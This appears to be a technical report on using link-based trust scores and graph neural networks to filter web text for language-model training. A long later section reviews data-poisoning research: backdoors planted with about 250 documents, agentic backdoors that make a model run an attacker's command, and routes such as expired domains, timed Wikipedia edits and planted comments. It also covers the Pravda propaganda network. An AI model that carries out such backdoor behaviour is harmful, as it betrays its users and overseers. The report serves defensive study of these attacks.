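All these studies used scores computed without seeds. No published work seems to have trained a language model on text selected by TrustRank or a similar score. The PageRank results are weak evidence about such a model, because TrustRank ranked the AltaVista sites quite differently and would select different text.

The trust scores for this experiment can be computed on one machine. According to *Page Rank in 2025*, a discussion on Common Crawl's mailing list, a laptop with 32 GiB of memory can process the domain graph, and existing tools can compute trust from it. The host graph is about twice as large, so it would need a bigger machine.

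A developer would then select the same number of tokens from the same cleaned pool in seven ways and train a model on each.

| Training text | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Random sample | The baseline |
| Highest PageRank | The effect of popularity |
| Highest trust | The effect of seeds |
| Highest text score | Current practice |
| Text score, with an easier threshold for trusted hosts | Whether trust adds to a classifier |
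| The same, with trust scores shuffled among similar hosts | Whether any gain really comes from trust |
| Text score plus the average text score of the host | Whether a simpler host score does as well |

The shuffled version is important because any change to the threshold also changes the mix of sites, and variety alone seems to affect the score. The shuffling should be among hosts of the same language and similar size. The last row matters because a developer with a finished crawl already has several pages from most large hosts. Averaging the text scores of those pages requires no link graph or seeds, so trust scores are worth computing only if they do better than that average.

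Each version needs at least three training runs. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a real gain of one point would be hard to tell from luck. Averaging three runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.41. Training a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes 240 GPU hours according to Li, Fang and colleagues and about 360 according to Badoni and colleagues. The 21 runs would take 5,000 to 7,600 GPU hours, or roughly $13,000 to $19,000 at $2.50 an hour.

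The developer should finalize the seed list before training anything, and ideally repeat the trust runs with a second list from different reviewers. The first round should use only English text and keep hosts that receive no trust in a separate group. Otherwise the result would depend mostly on how the filter treats unreferenced sites.

The tests also need to measure factual accuracy, because standard benchmarks mainly measure general ability. The full DataComp-LM suite contains a test of whether a model can tell popular misconceptions from facts, but it has only 219 questions, so each one changes the score by nearly half a percentage point. A larger set of questions that reliable and unreliable websites answer differently would be more informative.

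Selecting text by trust scores alone will probably work less well than using a text classifier on the standard benchmarks, because half of the variation in text scores is between pages of the same host, which a host score can't distinguish. It might still do slightly better than PageRank and random selection. It would be more useful if adding trust scores to the classifier improved results on the factual questions without hurting them elsewhere. If shuffled scores did just as well, a developer interested only in training quality could skip the link graph.

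## Learning credibility from links and labelled sites

TrustRank passes trust along links by a fixed rule, and the hand-checked seeds determine only where the trust starts. A developer with thousands of labelled sites can instead train a graph neural network, a program that learns from those labels how a site's neighbours should affect its score. The idea is about as old as TrustRank. In *Graph Neural Networks for Ranking Web Pages*, Scarselli, Hagenbuchner and colleagues (2005) used examples to train an early network to compute customised versions of PageRank.

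### One step of message passing

Each site starts with a few numbers that describe it, called features. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) describes GraphSAGE, a widely used neural network. At each step, GraphSAGE averages the numbers of a site's neighbours, appends that average to the site's own numbers and multiplies the combined list by learned weights. It then applies a simple function to the results, often one that turns negative values into zero.

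Suppose the features are a text score and the share of a site's incoming links that come from free blogs. Site A has 0.6 and 0.2. One neighbour has 0.9 and 0.1, and the other has 0.3 and 0.7, so their average is 0.6 and 0.4. The combined list is 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4. If the learned weights are 1, −1, 2, −2 for the first new number and −1, 1, −1, 2 for the second, site A gets:

first number = 0.6 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8

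second number = −0.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, which becomes 0

Site A's new numbers are 0.8 and 0. The program updates its neighbours with the same weights, so a second step brings in information from sites two links away. After the last step, more weights turn the numbers into a prediction, such as a 70% chance that the site is reliable. During training, the program repeatedly compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

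TrustRank is a special case in which each site has a single trust score, which it divides among its outgoing links. The weights are fixed at 0.85 for trust from neighbours and 0.15 for the seed allowance, and no score is negative.

A method by Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, lies between the two. A neural network predicts a label for each node from the node's own features, and a fixed rule then spreads the predictions:

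z = α · T · z + (1 − α) · h

This is the TrustRank formula with the predictions h in place of the seeds, although this version of T treats links as two-way. On four graphs of research papers and their authors, the method was 0.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than a standard network that learns weights for every step. The task was to sort papers by subject, so the result may not carry over to credibility. Still, learning the starting scores may matter more than learning how to spread them.

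### Correcting a spam classifier

Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2007), in *Know your Neighbors*, used neighbours' labels in a similar way to detect spam. They used a 2006 crawl of 77.9 million .uk pages on about 11,400 hosts. Volunteers labelled 2,725 hosts as normal or spam, and the team counted another 3,106 as normal without checking them, because their addresses had endings such as .ac.uk or .gov.uk.

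Linked hosts usually had the same label. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts that linked to them were also spam. For more than 75% of normal hosts, less than 20% of the labelled hosts that linked to them were spam. Universities and public bodies often link to one another, which probably explains part of the pattern.

The team first trained a classifier on 236 features of each host's links and text. They then tried spreading its spam predictions by a fixed rule, much like distrust propagation. In another method, they averaged the predictions for each host's neighbours, added the average as a new feature and retrained the classifier. Repeating this step once resembles two steps of message passing. The F-measure in the table combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

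| Method | Spam caught | Normal hosts wrongly flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |
| Predictions spread backwards by a fixed rule | 75.0% | 4.3% | 0.733 |
| Neighbours' average as a feature | 85.2% | 6.1% | 0.750 |
| The same, repeated once | 88.4% | 6.3% | 0.763 |

The learned correction beat the fixed rule and caught almost half of the spam that the classifier had missed. But these figures imply a precision of about 67% both before and after the correction, so about one in three flagged hosts was normal. That is too many for a filter that deletes whole hosts.

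### Unreliable news sites and their backlinks

Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) studied news sites rather than spam in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*. They collected 3,211 news domains with reliability labels, mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check. For each domain, they bought data from Ahrefs, a company that tracks links for search engine optimisers. The data included 24 features, plus the ten domains that linked to the site most and the ten it linked to most.

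The best graph network had an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.76 for the best model that used the features without the graph. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 84% and 83.5%. The two kinds of model also used different splits of the data, so the gain from the graph is uncertain.

Williams and colleagues retrained the same network on 11,327 labelled domains and 32,431 unlabelled domains that linked to them. Its accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 61% for calling every site reliable. Adding data on which Twitter users shared each site raised the accuracy only to 78.7%.

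The backlinks also helped find sites that nobody had listed. Carragher and colleagues followed links backwards from 1,179 unreliable sites to 270 domains that linked heavily to at least three of them. They then followed those domains' links forwards to 11,600 candidates, and classifiers cut these to about 2,000. In a sample of 200, people found that 47% often published misinformation and 42% weren't news sites. Among the news sites, 83% were unreliable. This is a good way to produce a list for reviewers, but about half the sites on it don't belong on a blacklist.

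The new sites also resembled the seeds, so a developer who starts with American political sites will mostly find more of them. About 80% of the new sites had servers in the United States, compared with 90% of the labelled domains, and most of the news sites in the sample were on the extreme right.

### Credibility scores for the whole web

Those studies covered thousands of news sites. CrediBench, which Kondrup and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, is far larger. It drops domains with fewer than three links, and its graphs for October to December 2024 still have 45 to 51 million domains and 1.0 to 1.2 billion links each.

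In one test, the team predicted the merged expert ratings of Lin and colleagues, which run from 0 to 1. In the other, they sorted the much larger DomainRel set into good and bad domains. To test links alone, they gave every domain random starting numbers, so the network could learn only from the pattern of links. For text, they used language models to turn a few pages from each domain into a list of numbers. The table shows the best result of each kind for December 2024.

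| Information used | Average error on expert ratings | Largest single error | Accuracy on good-or-bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 0.167 | 0.546 | 53.0% |
| Links alone | 0.128 | 0.763 | 68.9% |
| Text alone | 0.118 | 0.506 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 0.611 | 83.6% |
| Links and text, three months | 0.107 | 0.515 | 85.0% |

Links contain some information about credibility, but adding them to text reduced the error on the expert ratings by only 0.007. Even the best model's average error of 0.107 is large for a filter. A site with a true rating of 0.52, at the line Williams and colleagues drew between reliable and unreliable sites, could easily be scored 0.41 or 0.63.

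Links alone also produced the largest single errors. An error of 0.763 would give a site that experts rate 0.9 a score of about 0.14, so a developer who used only the link model would lose some excellent sites. Kondrup and colleagues suspect that domains with few links cause these errors.

The links-only model did better when it could use more distant sites. With up to 30 neighbours sampled per site, its error fell from 0.138 when it used only sites one link away to 0.129 when it used sites up to three links away. Sampling up to 125,000 direct neighbours gave a higher error of 0.145. This supports the basic assumption of trust propagation, that sites several links away are informative.

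But a links-only model trained on October's graph got 73.0% of the good-or-bad labels right that month and only 47.5% in November. With text added, accuracy hardly changed, from 81.4% to 81.2%. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the links-only model's drop to the monthly turnover of links. The random starting numbers may also contribute, because a network could learn to recognise particular well-connected domains by their numbers, which would be useless if the next graph assigned new ones. A developer would have to retrain the links-only model for every graph, whereas the TrustRank formula needs no training.

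### What the 85% measures

Only about 1.3% of the good-or-bad labels concern a site's credibility, because nearly all the labels come from phishing datasets. If the test set had the same mix, the credibility labels could change a model's accuracy by at most about 1.3 points. Their share of the test set is probably higher, since phishing sites disappear quickly and many would be missing from any one month's graph. Even at five times 1.3%, most of the 85% accuracy would depend on how well the model spots phishing.

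The model trained only on misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the mixed test set, with an F1 score of 32.0% averaged over the good and bad classes. A model that gives every site the same label would get exactly these scores. A shortage of labels can't fully explain the result, because training on Wikipedia's source lists, which are slightly shorter, gave 66.0%. Those lists cover more kinds of site, which may have helped.

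Kondrup and colleagues don't report how well the model trained on all the labels does on misinformation sites alone, the figure a corpus builder would most want. The expert ratings are a better guide for judging text, and links improved results on them only slightly.

### Learned weights or a fixed rule

None of these studies ran both TrustRank and a graph neural network starting from the same labelled sites. The closest comparison is *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), which connected 4,574 news domains that tended to appear in the same Telegram chats and classified sites as unreliable, questionable or reliable.

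A fixed rule that gave each site the average rating of its neighbours was right 38% of the time. Random guessing was right 36% of the time, and calling every site questionable would have scored 45%. GraphSAGE reached 53% without text and 63% with it, but it also used data on how each site's links spread, which the fixed rule didn't have. A neural network with the same data but no graph got 47% without text and 55% with it, so the graph added six to eight points. Without text, GraphSAGE found only 42 of the 171 unreliable sites. These results are only a rough guide to hyperlinks, because sharing a link in a chat is different from linking to a site.

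Learned models seem to be more accurate, but usually by a modest amount, and they need much more computation. Kondrup and colleagues used 12 GPUs for about two days, or nearly 600 GPU hours, to turn text into numbers for one month's graph.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* points out that graph methods can't judge a new domain that has no links yet. A network that also uses text has an advantage here because it can use the site's own features. CrediBench didn't test this, since it left out domains with few links.

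Trust scores computed by a fixed rule are easier to explain than the predictions of a graph neural network. A developer can split a trust score into the parts that came from each seed and show a site's owner which links carried them. A graph neural network mixes the features of many sites through thousands of weights, so the best explanation a developer can give for dropping a site may be a list of influential neighbours.

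Learned models are also easier to manipulate in some ways. Carragher and colleagues found that networks that used a site's outgoing links did best overall. They suggest this is because owners control those links, so the links reveal intent. But an owner who knows about the filter can easily add links to good sites.

Averaging also removes the limit on how much trust an attacker can spread. Suppose an attacker's hub gets one link from a good newspaper and links to 10,000 of the attacker's other sites, which have no other incoming links. TrustRank gives each of them a ten-thousandth of the trust the hub passes on. A network that averages over the sites linking in gives all 10,000 the hub's numbers undivided.

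### What guarantees remain

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) gives guarantees for methods whose output depends linearly on personalised PageRank. These include a close variant of the method by Klicpera and colleagues and some fixed rules for spreading labels. The developer lists the links an attacker might add or remove and limits the changes at each site. An algorithm then finds the worst graph the attacker could build. If a site keeps its label in that graph, no permitted attack can change it.

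Finding the exact worst case becomes impractical for large graphs when the total number of changed links is limited. The paper instead uses a method that may fail to certify a safe site but never certifies an unsafe one. All of this assumes that the starting predictions don't change, though an attacker could change them by rewriting the text on their own sites.

An attacker might corrupt the labels too, for instance by buying a site that the training set lists as reliable. The 2024 paper *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* compares how well different network designs withstand such attacks and finds that the ranking depends on the data and the attacker. A developer therefore can't simply pick the safest design in advance. On one artificial graph, for example, the design that ranked first against weak attacks ranked eighth against strong ones.

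Replacing TrustRank's hand-checked seeds with a classifier's predictions also weakens the attack-link bound, because any of the attacker's sites with convincing text would then start with some trust even if no other site linked to it.

A developer can use a learned model and keep the bound by first dropping every host below the TrustRank threshold, then letting the model remove more of the remaining hosts. Even an attacker who fools the model can't get more sites through than the threshold alone would allow. However, the model can't restore good sites that received little trust, which are where its use of text would help most.

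## Whether link scores catch planted text

A filter for poisoned text must miss far fewer pages than a spam filter, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to change what a model does. A few thousand missed spam pages hardly affect a model trained on billions of documents.

### How little text it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models need more poisoned samples. They planted a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was to respond with gibberish.

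They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scaled the amount of text with model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every set-up three times, for 72 models in all. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In the final *Olmo 3* mix, 250 documents would be one in every 12.6 million documents.

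A second experiment taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Both behaviours are simple, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether they survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with a more harmful behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command chosen by the attacker. The backdoor survived clean post-training and grew stronger as models got larger. But the strong results came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model misbehaved on only 1.4% of the test prompts in a single run, even with 32 tries at each. So 250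 documents are not enough for every behaviour, and harder ones probably need far more.

Changing a model's opinions also seems harder. Graf and colleagues planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens (about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments) raised how often it preferred that company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning on clean data, the gap between the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one shrank to 2.3 points.

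A developer can't count on finding a backdoor after training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year American intelligence research programme, that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be feasible. They also conclude that completely removing a known backdoor is still an unsolved problem.

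If 250 documents are enough to poison a model and an attacker gets n into the raw crawl, a filter has to remove more than 1 − 250/n of them, which is more than 75% when n is 1,000 and more than 99.75% when n is 100,000. A filter that blocks one route completely still fails if the attacker can get 250 documents in by another.

### How planted text gets in

The simplest way to plant text is to publish new sites. A government or company with more money can run a network of them and fill it with articles every day.

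An attacker can also buy a lapsed domain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets made up mostly of captions and image URLs. Each user downloads the images afresh, so a domain's current owner decides what the user receives. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets. The team bought some of the domains, served nothing from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for evidence that anyone had carried out this attack and found none.

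Six of the ten datasets now come with digital fingerprints, so a downloader can reject a file that has changed. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still lack them. Common Crawl is safer in one respect, because it stores the text itself and a domain's new owner can't alter an old crawl. But the next crawl will fetch whatever the new owner has published, and the links the old owner earned will still point to the domain.

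An attacker can also edit a widely trusted site. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but many datasets use periodic snapshots, which keep whatever is on the page when they are taken. Carlini and colleagues showed that the timing of these snapshots was predictable. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini group's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which is far more than 250 articles.

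Comments on ordinary pages need neither money nor good timing.

### How many comments survive

Graf and colleagues built a method called HalfLife to estimate the chance that a comment planted on a page ends up in a finished corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate them, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They didn't post anything on real sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the stored pages with their own and ran the pages through the public tools behind *Olmo 3*. Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the hand-written rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, or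 5.5% overall. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic for the defender. The 3.4% includes every page that shows comments, but in a larger count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) let people post without an account. If the same share applies here, the chance drops to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to try about 800,000 pages. Sites may also have bot protection that isn't visible in a stored page.

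The planted comments were also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the 250-document comparison, averaging 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with one short planted comment each would have the same effect.

The English filter removed most of the pages that reached it, but a corpus in many languages would keep more of them. Graf and colleagues also warn that an attacker could more easily saturate a language with little text online.

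Advertisements are a much less effective way to plant text than comments. Both put a stranger's words on somebody else's page, but the team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when the page's scripts run, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. The team then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs them. Most advertisements loaded, but inside separate frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text. The few slots with readable text contained no advertiser's words.

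### What each filter can see

In this section, a trust filter drops hosts with little or no trust, and a distrust filter flags sites that link to known bad ones.

| Route | Trust score | Distrust score | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sites that nobody links to | Removes them, along with honest unreferenced sites | Misses them unless they link to listed sites | Misses fluent text |
| Propaganda networks | Passes sites that news media or Wikipedia link to | Finds members that link to listed members, but also flags sites that cite them | Misses most, since the articles read like news |
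| Expired domains | Passes them while the old links last | Misses them | Misses fluent text |
| Edits to reference sites | Passes them | Misses them | Misses fluent edits |
| Comments on ordinary pages | Passes them on any trusted host | Misses them unless they contain a link to a listed site | Judges the whole page, so the comment hardly matters |

Suppose an attacker sets up 50 new sites of 20 pages each, and no other site links to them. Those 1,000 documents are four times the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient. The sites have zero trust, so a filter that drops every host without trust removes them all, along with every legitimate unreferenced site that isn't a seed. If the developer instead judges unreferenced sites with a text classifier, the classifier alone has to remove more than three-quarters of the attacker's pages to get below that number, and those pages may be well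 written.

A single link from an ordinary site helps the attacker a lot. Under the attack-link bound, the example link with 200 neighbours could get up to 28 of the attacker's sites past the threshold, or 560 documents at 20 pages each.

Now suppose the attacker posts 250 comments on trusted hosts. Each comment gets its host's score, so all of them pass the trust filter. Distrust doesn't help either. It caught many comment spammers in the past because they were trying to influence search engines and had to include links, but an attacker who wants a model to read a sentence doesn't need to include a link.

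If HalfLife's rates apply to these pages, the ordinary pipeline would leave about ten of the 250 comments. Text extraction and the text filters would remove all the others, mostly by discarding the pages for reasons unrelated to the comments.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, is the best-documented real case of what might be an attempt to plant text for language models. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by a research group at the Atlantic Council, linked the network to an IT company in Crimea. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual model, cites a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, so some researchers suspect they are meant for crawlers.

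Many respectable sites link to the network. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside sites that had linked to the network's articles in one year. Analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of these pages, including pages in *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, the author treated the article as a credible source. Another 11% mentioned the Russian origin without further warning, and 5% had the link somewhere peripheral, such as a comment section. Only 3% explained that the source belonged to an influence operation.

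Wikipedia also links to the Pravda network. In *"Pravda" Network*, CheckFirst counted more than 1,900 links across 44 language versions, 922 of them in the Russian one. A developer who used Wikipedia as a seed would pass trust directly to the network.

These links are easily enough to defeat a trust filter. Suppose each of the 919 sites has trust of 10⁻⁶ and 200 outgoing links, like the ordinary site in the earlier example. Together they pass on 919 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. At a threshold of 10⁻⁹, that could support as many as 26,000 sites, and the network has a few hundred at most. Some of them would still fail because the trust would be spread unevenly.

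Propagating distrust works a little better than propagating trust. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (Carragher, Herdrich and colleagues, 2025) lists 193 domains in the network, but only 99 had a link to or from another member. Following links between members from a known one could therefore never reach the remaining 94. The 99 linked domains did look suspicious, because some formed tight groups that linked heavily to one another, and the group with the most-linked sites drew its links from lower-quality domains than the other groups.

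Following links backwards from all the known members would flag the 919 outside sites that link to them. In the English sample, only about 5% of these were Russian state media or sites tied to Russian operations. The others flagged would include NewsGuard, which linked to the network to expose it.

Filtering single pages would do less damage than filtering whole sites. Dropping every page that links to the network would have removed 303 pages from the English sample. Only 3% of those pages exposed the operation, so the rule would remove fewer fact-checks than people usually fear. It would still remove otherwise sound articles that have one bad citation, and it would not remove the network's own text.

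Cruder operations are easier to detect from their links. Williams and Carley (2023), in *Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*, found low-quality sites, apparently built for the purpose, that sent millions of links to pro-Kremlin sites posing as think tanks. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, one of these pro-Kremlin sites, Global Research, had 22.1 million incoming links, more than all the American, European and Russian think tanks in the study combined. Most came from domains with very low PageRank, and TrustRank would mostly ignore such links.

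A blacklist is simpler than link scores and works better against the Pravda network. The *TildeOpen LLM* pipeline drops domains under EU sanctions, including the network's, and also filters Russian-language text by topic. But a blacklist can't catch copies on other sites. An analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, found that 80% of the sources on the network's German site were Telegram channels. Other sites can republish the same posts. A developer could keep the blocked articles as a reference set, look for near-copies on other hosts, and have someone read a sample before deleting anything.

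### Does it shape models or fill gaps?

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to be trying to influence chatbots rather than people, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) covered both reports.

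Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagree. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a site from the network, usually with some caution. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false.

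Their explanation is the data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited the network came from questions about narrow claims, where a chatbot searching the web could find little else. But ten of the 13 questions were narrow, so the test gave chatbots few chances to cite the network on well-covered subjects. Later results are mixed. Chatbots cited the network in response to two of the NDR journalists' 30 questions. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, a 2026 study by the British think tank Demos found that 16.6% of answers used another sanctioned Russian outlet's material in a way that could spread its claims, while 52% rejected them.

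None of these tests settles the question for a corpus builder. The chatbots in the study by Alyukov and colleagues could search the web, so their citations show what the search returned rather than what the models learned in pretraining. Measuring the effect of pretraining would require asking the same questions with search turned off, or training two models whose corpora differ only in whether they contain the network's articles. The low rates do suggest that any effect on the models is weak on subjects that reliable sources cover.

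The two explanations can both be true. An article in Lawfare argues that some failures come from gaps and others from deliberate flooding. Planted text should also have the most effect in training where there is a gap, because few honest documents contradict it. Obscure subjects are therefore the ones to check, and good sites on those subjects tend to have the least trust.

### Defences that work alongside link scores

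Graf and colleagues recommend removing comments during text extraction or filtering them more strictly than the rest of the page. They found comments on few pages, and 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so a small set of extraction rules would probably cover most of them. An article would keep its host's trust score and its comments would get none. Forums consist entirely of visitors' posts, so a developer has to rely on text filters and per-host caps there.

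Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues propose delaying new edits so that trusted moderators' corrections can reach the snapshot, or copying articles in random order so that nobody can predict when each one will be saved.

A domain's registration record can show that it lapsed and was registered again. A developer could then ignore links that predate the new registration when computing trust, so that the new owner starts from zero. This would penalize some honest owners. When Carlini and colleagues searched one dataset for domains that had changed hands and now served different files, the stricter of two comparisons flagged three, but two of these still had their original owners, whose records had lapsed for a while. A flag should therefore lead to a check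 of the text from before and after the new registration, not to automatic removal. Ownership records also can't reveal a break-in at a site that hasn't changed hands.

Searching a corpus for odd triggers or random strings would catch crude backdoors, including the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted. Some developers rewrite documents with a language model to improve quality, which has a similar effect. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased poisoned pages, the random characters survived in 1.2% of them, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

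Their experiment also gives some reason to doubt that an attacker can keep revising a text until it passes. They had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the comments didn't survive filtering significantly more often. This is probably because the filters judge the whole page, and the attacker could change only the comment. An attacker who controls the whole page can change more of what the filters judge.

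A search for suspicious content can fail completely if the content isn't there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret answer to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They computed passages that affected the model during training much as the secret would have, and these needed to make up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained on their data.

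The method requires knowing the model's design and how it splits text into tokens, and it was tested on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because it chooses tokens for their effect rather than their meaning, a filter for garbled text might well remove the passages. But developers can't assume that reading a document will reveal what a model will learn from it. That gives them a reason to use evidence about where a text came from, even if links provide only part of that evidence.

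### No direct test so far

Nobody seems to have planted text in a corpus, filtered the corpus by trust or distrust scores and measured how much of the planted text remained. Graf and colleagues recommend filtering text by where it comes from but did not test this. Carlini and colleagues regard any attempt to decide which domains deserve trust as ad hoc at best. The verdicts on link scores in the table above are therefore inferred from how the formulas work and from cases such as the Pravda network.

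A first test would need no model training. HalfLife multiplies the chances that planted text survives each stage, so a developer could add a stage for the trust filter and look up the sampled pages' hosts in Common Crawl's graph. For comments, the new stage's survival rate would be the share of otherwise surviving pages whose hosts pass the trust threshold. If that share were close to 100%, the filter would add almost no protection. The share would be lower if many of the comment pages were on neglected blogs, but an attacker could respond by choosing better-linked hosts. The developer should also report how many clean pages the filter removes, since removing clean and poisoned pages in equal proportion would shrink the corpus without lowering the share that is poisoned.
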